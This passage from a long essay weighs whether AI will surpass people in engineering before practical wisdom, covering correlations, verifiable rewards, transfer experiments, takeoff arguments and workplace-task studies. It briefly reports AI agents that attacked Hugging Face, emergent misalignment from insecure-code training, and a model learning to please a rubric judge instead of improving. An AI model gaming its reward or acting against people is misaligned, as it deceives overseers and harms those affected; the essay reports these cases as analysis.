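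The evidence is thin. Some of the bias tests seem to have only a few questions, since scores such as 0, 0.33 and 0.5 are common. o1's average was lowered by its score of zero for the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence over events. Resistance to bias is only a small part of practical wisdom, and these models are old. But the comparison is closer to what a forecaster needs than a correlation across all models, and researchers could easily repeat it with current models and more questions.

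### Why even a perfect correlation would not fix the dates

Suppose researchers had good tests of both abilities and found that they were perfectly correlated. AI could still surpass people in one years before the other. Let E be an AI's engineering ability and W its practical wisdom, each measured in standard deviations above the chosen human baseline, so that AI crosses each threshold at zero. The two are perfectly correlated whenever

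W = a + bE

for any a and any positive b. At the moment AI surpasses people in engineering, E is zero and W equals a. If a is negative, practical wisdom comes later, and if a is positive, it came first. Only if a is zero do the crossing dates coincide.

For example, suppose that E is −1 today and rises by one each year, and that W = −2 + 0.5E (all invented numbers). AI surpasses people in engineering after one year, when W is −2. It surpasses them in practical wisdom four years later, when E is 4 and W reaches zero. The correlation between E and W is 1 throughout. It would also be 1 if a were zero instead of −2, but then AI would surpass people in both abilities at the same time. Two unrelated abilities could also reach the human level in the same month by chance.

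A forecaster needs to know a, which requires comparing AI with people on both abilities at the same time, and b, which is how fast judgement improves relative to engineering. A later section explains how to turn these into dates. The correlation shows only how accurately a forecaster can estimate judgement from engineering, provided that the relationship continues to hold. If it is low, the date for practical wisdom remains very uncertain even with a perfect forecast of engineering.

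A proper study would test successive models from several developers on both abilities, with human scores for each. It would check whether the models with the largest gains in engineering also made the largest gains in judgement. Comparing gains instead of levels would remove most of the trend that comes from both abilities improving over time. The study would need more than 20 pairs of successive models, because with 20 pairs and a correlation of 0.5 between the gains, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77.

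The tests of judgement would also have to be reliable, meaning that a model gets a similar score on a different set of questions. Random error in either test lowers the correlation a study observes. The expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If an engineering test has a reliability of 0.9 and a judgement test one of 0.4 (both invented), two perfectly correlated abilities will show a correlation of only 0.6. Gains in scores usually contain more random error than the scores themselves, so the correlation between gains is lowered further. An analyst who ignored this would mistake the effect of an unreliable wisdom test for evidence that engineering and practical wisdom do not rise together.

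## Why the two abilities might come apart or stay together

A correlation between engineering ability and practical wisdom helps a forecaster only if it lasts, and that depends on what causes it. The number of years until AI surpasses people in an ability is

T = (H − A) / g

where H is the human baseline, A is the AI's current level, and g is how much the AI improves each year. The units cancel, so a forecaster can compare T for engineering with T for practical wisdom even though no common scale measures both. The arguments below are about how good people are (H), how good AI already is (A), or what speeds up and slows down its progress (g).

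### Evolution and the human baseline

Knight Lee argues that natural selection strongly favoured good judgement in our ancestors but did little to favour engineering ability. Once one person had invented the spear, everyone else could copy it. People could improve it by trial and error with stone, without the talent needed to design a jumbo jet. A brilliant inventor might have achieved nothing if all the practical tools of the era already existed. If Lee is right, H is high for wisdom and low for engineering.

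Lee compares engineering with mental arithmetic. By some estimates, the brain has more computing power than a machine that does a quadrillion calculations a second, yet we can't add 3,141,593 and 2,718,282 in our heads. Lee guesses that people are inefficient at engineering too, though less so. We wouldn't notice, because other animals are even worse and because the laws of physics may make it easy enough for poor engineers to build an industrial civilisation.

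The argument resembles Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He attributed this to evolution, which had refined perception and movement over an enormous span of time, whereas abstract reasoning is recent.

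Moravec's paradox supports Lee only in part. It suggests that AI will be slow to master hands-on engineering, which depends on perception and movement, and slow to read people's moods and intentions. But it doesn't necessarily suggest that AI will be slow to judge whether a town should borrow money for a footbridge, since councils and loans are as recent as engineering. The pattern also has exceptions. Recognising faces is a very old ability, but computers now do it about as well as people.

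Herd, the commenter on Lee's post, agreed that people have something like a wisdom advantage, but thought that the evolved sense of danger behind it would also help human engineers. He rated early AGI and people about even at engineering. However, an evolved sense of danger is much narrower than practical wisdom. Natural selection favoured people who survived and had children, and many of them may have been poor judges of what was worth doing.

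People can also be good at something that evolution selected for only weakly. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, points out that evolution never selected for true philosophical beliefs, but gave people a general capacity to reason that let them reach some anyway. People could be good at engineering for the same reason. Even if H is high for wisdom, A may be high as well, because a language model learns from text written by people who already have evolved judgement and doesn't have to repeat the evolution that produced it.

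### Learning judgement from other people's experience

Lee's test of long-term wisdom, described earlier, takes years. Herd replied that people become wise mainly by paying attention to stories about others who tried something and succeeded or failed, rather than by waiting for the results of their own decisions, and that an AI can read more of those stories, faster.

Lee called this a very good point but doubted that it would make an AI much wiser. People pass on the most interesting stories, favour those that confirm what they already believe, and unintentionally leave out or distort important details. Someone in an echo chamber may feel wiser with every story and end up with a completely wrong picture of the world. Lee guessed that an unwise person who spent decades studying other people's experience might become one standard deviation wiser, but not much more.

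A simple model shows why the benefit could level off. Suppose each story misleads the reader in two ways, through a bias b that all the stories share and through an error specific to that story, with standard deviation s. If the specific errors are independent, the typical error after n stories is

√(b² + s²/n)

Suppose, for illustration, that b is 1 and s is 3. The error is then 3.16 after one story, 1.41 after nine, and 1.04 after a hundred, and no number of additional stories can bring it below 1. With these values, an AI that had read everything would judge hardly any better than a person who had carefully read a hundred stories.

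But different records have different biases. Accident investigators, courts and auditors write down failures that the people involved would rather forget, and a reader who compares a chief executive's memoir with the bankruptcy filing can correct for some of the memoir's bias. This takes judgement, which is why Lee thinks a reader needs some intuitive wisdom to begin with. So Lee's reply gives a reason to expect the gains from reading to slow down, but we can't tell from it whether they will slow down below or above the human baseline.

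Herd also suggested that longer thought can replace intuition. Lee had already allowed for this in the post, saying that an AI might make superhuman decisions just by thinking longer about everything it could regret and being less overconfident from ego. In the later exchange, Lee was less sure that more thinking would help much. The agents that attempted unpublished research, described earlier, support this doubt. They stopped looking for new ideas with days left, so extra time helps little if an agent misjudges how to use it.

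### Training on work that a program can check

Lee's other argument, about g, is that developers don't understand the networks they train and can improve them only where they can evaluate the result. They can correct an AI's judgement when the AI makes mistakes people would notice, but they can't easily evaluate long-term wisdom above the human level. Engineering, at least in software, doesn't have this problem.

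*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, explains that developers train models on verifiable tasks because they often can't demonstrate the best way to solve a problem but can check whether an answer is right.

In a common version of the method, the model attempts the same task several times. For a programming task, the checker runs tests on each attempt and gives it a reward R of 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. The training software then compares each reward with the average for the group:

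advantage = R − average R

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average score is 0.25, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has one of −0.25. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so developers need tasks that the model can sometimes solve.

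This works because checks are fast and take little computing power. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with an automatic check. The check scored 1,024 attempts in each of 60 rounds, 61,440 in all, and the run took 2.6 hours on one computer with eight graphics processors.

Business strategy, which Toner contrasts with code, has no such check. To train a model on strategy as Yin and colleagues trained theirs on mathematics, a developer would have to try 61,440 strategies in real companies and wait years for the results. The developer also couldn't return a company to its starting point to try seven other strategies under the same conditions, so luck would obscure much of the difference between strategies. Tasks that aren't intellectually difficult can have the same problem. Toner's example is planning a child's summer,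 where no program can check which choice was right among camps with different dates, reviews and friends attending.

The best-supported reason to expect AI to improve faster at software engineering than at practical wisdom is that programs can check software automatically. This reason is weaker for engineering as a whole, because a program can't check most of what happens on a building site.

### Context, adversaries and physical work

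Toner gives three more reasons why AI's abilities might stay uneven. One is that some jobs depend on context that nobody has written down. A programmer can paste a whole code base into a model's input. But the colleague who manages finances at Toner's research centre at Georgetown University has to know which of the university's guidance documents are out of date, whom to ask for an exception, and whether that person prefers email or a phone call. She also has to stay on good terms with those people so they will help her.

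Aristotle thought practical wisdom requires something close to this knowledge of particulars, so missing context should slow AI's progress in judgement. It also slows progress in engineering when the work goes beyond a self-contained task. For example, an engineer may remember why a valve is in an odd place but never have recorded the reason.

Adversaries can also delay one ability more than the other. A team of scientists can use AI where nobody wants it to fail, whereas an army or a public website has opponents who will try to trick it. People who negotiate or allocate money face others who try to deceive them, so a manager who is wise among friends may do badly in business. Security engineers face adversaries too. Whether adversaries delay engineering or wisdom more therefore depends on which jobs a forecaster uses to set the thresholds.

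The need for physical work mostly delays AI's progress in engineering, rather than in practical wisdom. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds a part in a machine shop, finds that it doesn't quite work, figures out why, and builds another. Toner doubts that an AI without hands-on experience could advise him as well as a senior scientist with decades in the laboratory, even though the scientist could in theory advise him by phone. Physical presence also matters for some kinds of judgement. An event planner learns something from walking through a hall, and an executive has to manage a room full of people with different goals.

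These causes make it likely that AI will surpass people at different jobs at different times, but they don't favour engineering or practical wisdom overall. Toner thinks AI is probably improving at many of these things and may eventually overcome the obstacles.

### Incentives and philosophical competence

Developers have strong commercial reasons to improve their models' engineering, because a company can sell working code and use it to build its next model. The demand for judgement is less obvious but also large. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use of language models involves open-ended writing, such as advice, explanations and brainstorming. But customers choose advice they like when they read it, which may not be advice they are glad of five years later, so a developer can earn more by making advice pleasant than by making it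 wise.

Bad conduct by agents costs developers money directly, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If poor judgement becomes the main obstacle to selling more capable agents, companies will have as much reason to improve it as they now have to improve coding. That would tend to shorten the time practical wisdom takes to catch up once engineering has pulled ahead.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, argues in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that a good long-term future depends on right answers to many hard philosophical questions. He fears that technology will advance faster than philosophy, giving people new powers without the wisdom to handle them. We understand how science makes progress much better than how philosophy does, and Dai would find it suspicious if the same AI methods worked equally well for both. Engineers also get more reliable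 feedback, since a bridge built on a false theory of materials may fall down, while a society may never find out that its moral theory is false.

Optimists argue that the general intelligence that makes an AI superhuman elsewhere might also make it good at philosophy by default, and that progress could be quick because philosophy needs no physical experiments. If general intelligence isn't enough, developers could train several AIs to reason in different ways, see which does best on questions with checkable answers, and then ask that one the questions whose answers nobody can check. Bentham's Bulldog credits this plan to Carl Shulman. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks it likely that AIs will at least get closer than people do.

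Shulman's plan depends on good reasoning in one domain also being good reasoning in the other. Bentham's Bulldog admits that it could fail if the right answers in ethics depend on starting from the right intuitions. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, as Carlsmith notes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, people can test a forecasting method by grading old or short-range forecasts, but they never get such results in ethics. Carlsmith also suspects that the way people extend their moral concepts to new cases is partly specific to humans, in which case an AI might learn it more like a culture's customs than like mathematics.

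Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, still expects sufficiently advanced AIs to become capable of good philosophy by default. He thinks getting them to use that capability is the harder problem. But the capability could take a long time to arrive, and Carlsmith notes that it may matter a great deal whether it comes early. So Dai could be right about which ability arrives first even if the optimists are right about what AI will eventually be able to do.

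Practical wisdom also involves more than philosophical competence. Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation, interviewed Dai on topics including whether AI's wisdom must lag behind its coding, mathematics and science. In that interview, "wisdom" meant philosophical and strategic competence. Many practical decisions need little philosophy, so Dai's argument gives a reason to expect AI to lag mainly on decisions that depend on unsettled philosophical questions.

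### What the two abilities share

The main reason to expect the two abilities to rise together is that one network learns both, using the same parameters to predict text about bridges, lawsuits, marriages and software. This shared training could explain part of the general factor described in the previous section.

Some researchers think the two abilities are more closely linked. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview with the AI safety researcher davidad, reports that successive frontier models surprised him in 2025 by answering his questions about wisdom well. He had earlier drawn a pessimistic lesson from AlphaGo Zero, a program that became superhuman at the game of Go without acquiring human values. To explain the change, he draws on research into emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code, can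 make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. If a model's coding habits and values are linked like this, training in one could also improve the other. But davidad's report is one expert's impression of what models say, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face show that a model's stated view may have little effect on its actions.

#### Experiments on transfer

Researchers can test for a link by training a model on mathematics alone and measuring what else changes. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first compared more than 20 publicly available models tuned for reasoning. Most that did well at mathematics had not carried their gains over to other domains. The training method made the biggest difference, with models trained by reinforcement learning carrying over more of their gains than models trained to imitate written solutions.

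Huan and colleagues then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems using different methods. The table gives the average accuracy for each group of four tests. The third group covers conversation, common sense about time, following instructions, and detecting made-up claims.

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks with little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
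| None beyond the base model | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Imitating a stronger model's long solutions | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Imitation nearly doubled the mathematics score and more than halved the score on tasks with little reasoning, so training can improve one ability while weakening another in the same network. Reinforcement learning improved all three groups, which is some evidence for coupling, but the gain on tasks with little reasoning came mostly from one conversation test. Huan and colleagues measure transfer with a transferability index, which is the average relative gain on other tasks as a percentage of the relative gain in mathematics. For tasks with little reasoning the index was 29%, but it falls to about 5%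 without the conversation test, on which the base model scored only 10%. Instruction following rose only from 69.2% to 70.0%.

Yin and colleagues separated the effect of which problems a model practises on from the effect of how training scores its answers, which earlier comparisons had mixed up. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, some on mathematics and others on open-ended chat requests. Each run scored answers with either an automatic check or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The chat column below shows the length-adjusted percentage of prompts on which an AI judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer.

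| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics improved programming as much as any other method, although the problems included almost no programming. It also raised the chat score by 25.6 points, compared with 56.9 for chat training. Other researchers trained a model on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, also checking its answers automatically against known ones, but it still scored lower in chat than the chat-trained model, at 30.3%.

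Transfer was much stronger in the opposite direction, from chat to mathematics. Chat training produced 93% of the gain in mathematics without using any correct answers. If judgement works like chat, a company that trains its models to give better advice may also get much of the gain in reasoning, which would keep the two abilities closer together.

Yin and colleagues also trained models in two stages. When they trained a model on automatically checked mathematics after chat, its chat score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, though its score on a second chat benchmark did not fall. More training on checkable work may therefore reduce some open-ended ability, but whether a loss appears depends on the test.

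These results held for a somewhat larger model and under a second AI judge, although that judge gave much lower scores. They still give little direct evidence about practical wisdom. The models were tiny by current standards and answered single requests without extended reasoning. A judge that prefers clear, friendly answers may give bad advice a high score. Part of the chat gain may also come from teaching an untrained model to answer questions at all, an easy improvement that the best systems made years ago. The comparisons in the previous section measure something closer to judgement and give less support for transfer, because reasoning training left models about as prone to bias as before.

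A better experiment, which none of these studies ran, would be to train a model only on checkable tasks and test it before and after that training on decisions such as when to abandon a project.

### Rewards for work that no program can check

Developers don't have to rely on transfer if they can score judgement itself. One way is to turn a rubric, like the ones philosophers wrote for MoReBench, into a reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that the automatic check is a special case of this. With k criteria, the reward is in essence

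r = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

where each c is the score on one criterion and each w is its weight. With a single criterion, a weight of 1, and c equal to 1 only if the answer matches the correct one, this is the reward for a mathematics problem. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which checks for closed problems and rubrics for open ones did better together than either alone. Rubrics could therefore let developers use much the same training for advice as for code.

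The model may learn to please the judge rather than write better. Motwani and colleagues trained a small model to write stories, which were scored against a fixed rubric. The reward rose steadily almost to its maximum, but the stories stopped improving after a few hundred training steps. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a similar tendency to produce fluent, low-quality text in models that developers optimise for open-ended writing without a reliable check.

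Motwani and colleagues found a way to delay this. They had a frozen copy of the original model compare stories in pairs, and added a new judging criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion got half the weight and the older ones shared the rest, so the model could not gain for long by exploiting any one of them. The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. On one fiction benchmark it beat the original model 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained with a fixed rubric, and human readers preferred its stories 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, a test of health conversations, the method improved on the original model by 14.6%.

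The model learned only from a copy of itself. This can work because recognising a good story is easier than writing one. When the original model wrote several stories and selected the one it rated highest, a stronger AI preferred that story to a single attempt more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of stories.

Good decisions may not be as easy to recognise. To tell whether a chess move is best, a player has to work out what happens after the alternatives, which is most of the work of finding the move. Business strategy may be similar. A grader using a rubric can reward a plan for considering competitors, but not for correctly predicting what they will do. Rubrics are therefore more likely to speed up progress on advice, which people can assess by reading it, than on long-term decisions. Motwani and colleagues themselves write that the gap between open-ended and checkable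 tasks has widened as developers have scaled up reinforcement learning.

### Why practical wisdom might come first

AI has a head start in judgement because people have written down advice, confessions, court rulings and histories for thousands of years, and a language model learns from a vast amount of this before anyone trains it for a particular job. An experienced builder's feel for wet concrete is much harder to find in print. This difference raises A for practical wisdom and helps explain why people rated GPT-4o's moral advice so highly.

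The human baseline may also be lower than Lee supposes. People often judge badly because they are tired, proud or frightened, or because they want to be right. Bentham's Bulldog adds that we neglect the scale of a problem when we can't picture it. An AI with only average insight could surpass the median adult by avoiding some of these errors, although models have biases of their own. An AI can also use the written record to combine the views of many people, which cancels out their individual mistakes but not the ones they share. This is therefore more likely to help it surpass the median adult than the wisest people.

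Physical engineering needs experiments that take time. A hypothetical laboratory that built and tested ten prototypes a day would need almost 17 years to make the 61,440 attempts that Yin and colleagues scored in an afternoon. Toner notes that robots can already run some experiments in materials science, such as mixing powders and measuring the result, but laboratories that depend on tinkering are much harder to automate. Simulations help where engineers understand the physics well, and many laboratories can work in parallel. Even so, an AI that must deliver working machines has to wait for physical tests in a way that an adviser doesn't.

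The case that AI will surpass people in practical wisdom first is weakest if practical wisdom includes acting well as well as giving good advice. The written record contains much more about what people advised than about what it is like to manage a budget for a year, and an AI can't learn from reading alone whether it will keep to its limits under pressure. Long-term decisions need real-world feedback as much as prototypes do. So AI could surpass people first at advice, then at software engineering, and only much later at running an organisation or building a bridge.

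### Which arguments decide the order

Any of these effects can change which ability comes first if it is large enough. Suppose, for illustration, that AI is two years from surpassing people in engineering and four years from surpassing them in practical wisdom. If automatic checks double the speed of progress in engineering, AI surpasses people there in one year, so the gap widens but the order stays the same. If slow experiments instead cut the original speed to a third, engineering takes six years and practical wisdom comes first.

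| Argument | What it affects | Order it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution favoured judgement | Human baseline (H) | Engineering first |
| AI learns from the record of human advice | AI's current level (A) | Wisdom first |
| Programs can check code | Speed of progress (g) in software | Engineering first |
| Physical experiments are slow | Speed of progress (g) in physical engineering | Wisdom first |
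| Context is missing or adversaries interfere | Speed of progress (g) in both | Depends on the jobs compared |
| Both abilities share training and gains transfer | How closely the two speeds are linked | Neither |

Transfer between the two abilities doesn't favour either order, but it changes which of the other arguments matter. If progress in one always brings a fixed amount of progress in the other, developers can't make engineering get ahead by concentrating on it. The order then depends on how far AI has to go in each, so the arguments about evolution and the written record become decisive. If transfer is weak, the arguments about automatic checks and slow experiments matter more. The transfer experiments suggest something in between, with near-complete transfer from mathematics to programming and partial transfer to conversation.

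If the threshold for practical wisdom is responsible conduct over months, AI is more likely to surpass humans in software engineering first. Developers can check code millions of times during training, but there is very little evidence that such training improves conduct. The order is much less certain for physical engineering because it and practical wisdom both require slow feedback from the world. If forecasters accept that AI has already crossed one of their two thresholds but not the other, the order is settled, and the causes affect only how long AI will take to cross the second.

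## Whether a sudden jump could carry AI past humans in both

Knight Lee allowed one exception, a single sudden jump, to the claim that AI will surpass people in engineering and practical wisdom at different times. A sudden jump is a gain far larger than the earlier trend predicts, in a period too short for people to respond. The exception applies only if the jump happens and raises both abilities.

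### What a jump would have to do

Suppose AI is 0.5 standard deviations below the human baseline in engineering and 2 below it in practical wisdom, and gains 0.5 a year in each (all invented numbers). The table shows how jumps of various sizes today would change when AI passes the baseline in each.

| Jump today | Engineering | Practical wisdom | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | In 1 year | In 4 years | 3 years |
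| 1 in engineering only | Today | In 4 years | 4 years |
| 1 in both | Today | In 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 in both | Today | Today | None |

AI would surpass humans in both at the same time only if the jump improved both abilities and was large enough to close the wider gap. A smaller jump in both would shorten the time between the two dates. A jump in engineering alone would lengthen it, because AI would still take four years to surpass people in practical wisdom.

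The jump also has to come before AI crosses either threshold. Forecasters who compare AI with software contractors think it passed them in engineering in late 2025 or early 2026. On their view, a later jump could shorten the gap between the two crossings but couldn't make them simultaneous. Lee's exception could still apply under stricter thresholds, such as delivering whole projects for engineering and a year of responsible conduct for practical wisdom. But AI is further from those thresholds, so the jump would have to be larger.

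### How wide the human range is

The best-known argument for a rapid gain comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he draws a scale of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the low end. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and at most minor genetic differences, whereas a chimpanzee's brain is designed very differently. He adds that evolution shaped human brains for hunting and arguing over the meat, not for physics, so there should be much room above Einstein.

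Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) restates this as a warning to forecasters. People tend to assume that a mouse and a chimpanzee are about as far apart in intelligence as an average person and Einstein. By measures such as the number of neurons or the amount of evolution required, the gap between the two people is trivial compared with the immense gap between the animals. An AI that improved steadily on such a scale would take a long time to reach the human range and very little time to pass through it.

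Yudkowsky has since accepted that he underestimated how long AI would take to cross the human range, though he points out that it took less than 7% of the field's 75-year history, or about five years. That is quick for the field, but AI could still surpass humans in engineering and in practical wisdom several years apart.

Even if the human range is narrow, AI could enter it at different times in different abilities. It could go from the level of the worst engineers to that of the best in one year, and make the same jump in judgement five years later. Yudkowsky's scale rules this out only because it has a single dimension.

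AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* answers this kind of objection with an analogy to size. A machine might be taller than a person but lighter, so "larger than a human" is hard to define exactly, yet machines can obviously be larger than people. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI can never surpass people overall, but a growing machine may exceed a person's height long before it exceeds their weight, and the forecaster wants both dates. A reader of the post expects AI always to do some things that look incredibly dumb, however skilled it becomes, just as very capable people can fall for conspiracy theories.

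### One ability or many parts

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished fast takeoffs, which last minutes to days, from moderate ones, which last months or years, and slow ones, which last decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. A moderate takeoff lasting three years could still leave two years between AI surpassing humans in engineering and surpassing them in practical wisdom.

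Hanson argues that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks on average. Doing them well probably takes thousands of good parts, so there is no single place to improve it. He compares imagining that one project could invent superintelligence to imagining, in the year 1000, that one blacksmith could create an industry. In his experience, the choice between reasonable overall designs never made a huge difference, and getting many details right mattered more.

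He also points out that if most tasks draw on many modules, scores on different tasks will correlate even when the quality of each module varies independently. For example, if two tasks each depend equally on ten independent modules and have five in common, their scores will correlate at 0.5. The general factor described earlier, even if it is strong, therefore doesn't prove that developers could raise every ability by improving one thing.

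Some of Hanson's expectations now look wrong. He thought software might rival human abilities "in centuries", and he expected people to build up the modules piece by piece, but language models acquired a wide range of abilities when developers trained one network on a large amount of text. His argument against a single project outrunning the rest of the world doesn't rule out a sudden jump, because every company's AI could jump at about the same time.

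#### Why many rises make a smooth curve

The computer scientist Boaz Barak reaches a similar conclusion in *The shape of AGI* (2023) without assuming that people build each part by hand. He accepts that a single ability can appear quickly, following an S-shaped curve. But a job requires many abilities, and if they appear at different times, their average rises slowly.

The effect is easy to calculate. Measure how spread out each S-curve is in time by a standard deviation a, and let b be the standard deviation of the dates at which the abilities reach their midpoints. With many abilities, the spread of the average curve is

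√(a² + b²)

In an invented example, if each ability has a spread of 3 months and their midpoints have a spread of 24 months, the average has a spread of about 24.2 months. If the midpoints also have a spread of only 3 months, the average's spread falls to 4.2 months and looks like a jump. Barak's argument therefore depends on the abilities arriving at different times. It would fail if many of them depended on the same missing capability, such as reliable memory of events from weeks earlier.

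It also matters whether doing a job well depends on the average of the abilities it requires or on the weakest one. A charity director who is excellent at budgets, staff and planning but ignores the limits of their authority is a bad director, even though their average ability is high. If practical wisdom is like this, AI will fall short until it acquires the last necessary ability, and then it may appear to become wise suddenly. But this also makes it less likely that AI becomes wise at the same time as it surpasses people in engineering, because the last ability it needs for wisdom may not be the last one it needs for engineering.

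Barak adds that abilities have grown roughly with the logarithm of computing power, so a model that uses ten times as much is only modestly better. By one estimate, training GPT-4 took about 100 times as much computing power as training GPT-3.5. Barak compares the improvement to the difference between a high-school student and a college student, not between a chimpanzee and a human.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, also expects progress to be continuous, but not slow. He thinks very powerful AI will transform the economy some years before AI becomes incredibly powerful. He treats improving AI as one task among many, and guessed that AI would be superhuman at between 15% and 60% of tasks before it was superhuman at AI research. He admitted that he had made the range up, but if it's even roughly right, AI is unlikely to surpass people in everything at once.

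#### The case for a shared threshold

In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger respond to critics who think Yudkowsky paid too much attention to recursive self-improvement, the process by which an AI improves its own design. Soares himself expects abrupt gains mainly for a different reason. He thinks natural selection pushed humans past some threshold that chimpanzees never crossed, after which human abilities grew by other means, and he expects AI to cross similar thresholds.

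People who share this view point to the history of science. Evolution didn't give humans separate mental abilities for astrophysics, economics and biotechnology, yet all the sciences appeared within a few centuries. Some general ability must have been enough for all of them, so an AI that can do one science properly should soon be able to do the rest.

This is the best argument for a jump that carries AI past people in both abilities, because it gives a reason for the gain to be general. But its main example is the growth of science, and while engineering improved enormously over those centuries, it is hard to point to a comparable improvement in people's judgement about what is worth doing. People still read Aristotle on practical wisdom, even though engineers no longer have any use for his physics. The growth of science may also mostly reflect accumulated knowledge rather than individual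 ability, in which case it is little evidence about either kind of threshold.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

A score can jump suddenly even when the ability behind it grows smoothly. Wei and colleagues (2022) described "emergent" abilities that nobody could predict by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that these apparent jumps come from using scores that don't rise in proportion to the underlying improvement.

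If a model must get all 20 steps of a task right to pass, and it gets each step right independently with probability p, it passes with probability p²⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of passing the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The model's accuracy on each step improves steadily from 80% to 99%, but someone who saw only the pass rate would think it had suddenly learned to do the task.

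The leap in the pass rate still matters to anyone who needs the whole task done. A program that fails on one step in ten may be useless, so its users experience a sudden change when it becomes reliable enough to finish the task. But the leap doesn't show that anything sudden happened inside the model, or that its other abilities rose at the same time.

AI progress may look more sudden in engineering than in practical wisdom even if both improve in the same way. Assessors often score software as pass or fail, which produces sharp rises, but usually rate advice on a scale, which produces gradual ones. A forecaster could mistake this difference in scoring for evidence that engineering is more prone to jumps. It would be better to use both scoring methods for each skill, for instance by giving partial credit for unfinished programs and recording whether a manager got through a whole year without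 a serious error.

### Evidence from thousands of workplace tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (July 2026 version), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group, tested whether AI progress across ordinary work is abrupt or gradual. They call progress a crashing wave when AI goes quickly from nearly always failing at a narrow set of tasks to nearly always succeeding, and a rising tide when it improves gradually at many tasks at once.

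The researchers started with the US Department of Labor's database of occupational tasks and used GPT-4 to select those on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, including all the information needed to complete them. The results cover 6,648 tasks, 12,078 examples and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five models' answers to an example, without being told that the answers came from AI. They gave 60,845 ratings.

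The scale ran from 1 to 9, and a 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models of each period scored at least 7 about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and just over 70% of the time in the third quarter of 2025.

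#### Why the result favours gradual progress

Mertens and colleagues fitted the kind of curve METR uses to relate success to the length of a task, and theirs was much flatter. When a task took people ten times as long, the log-odds of success fell by only 0.27, which lowers a 60% success rate to about 53%. They estimate that the log-odds fall by 1.08 on the software tasks in METR's original study, which would lower a 60% rate to about 34%. Newer models outperformed older ones by a similar amount on short and long tasks, and the gains were also broadly similar across types of job.

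On the release-date trend, success on any one task rises slowly. The log-odds of success for the leading models rose by about 0.41 a year. Going from 10% to 90% success on a typical task requires a rise of about 4.4, which takes almost eleven years at that rate. Even on METR's steeper curves, the change isn't sudden. For the hypothetical model used earlier, whose log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, the same change takes 7.3 doublings of the time horizon, or about two years and seven months if the horizon doubles every 131 days.

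The same data can make progress look much faster when it is measured by task length. The length of task that the leading models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is at the fast end of existing estimates. But because success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, a small rise in success at every length greatly increases the length of task that models can complete at a given rate. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

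If the trend continues, they expect success at the minimum standard to reach 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030. They regard this as an upper bound, since growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow. However, the projection leaves out both slowdown and acceleration, so forecasters can't use it to judge whether AI that automates AI research would make progress faster than the trend.

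#### What it implies for the two abilities

The study also reports results by type of job, which allows a rough comparison between engineering and work that depends on judgement. The rates below combine all 41 models.

| Type of job | Ratings | Acceptable without edits | Average time for a person | Change in log-odds when a task takes ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 2,725 | 55.1% | 21.3 hours | −0.34 |
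| Management | 6,510 | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | −0.28 |
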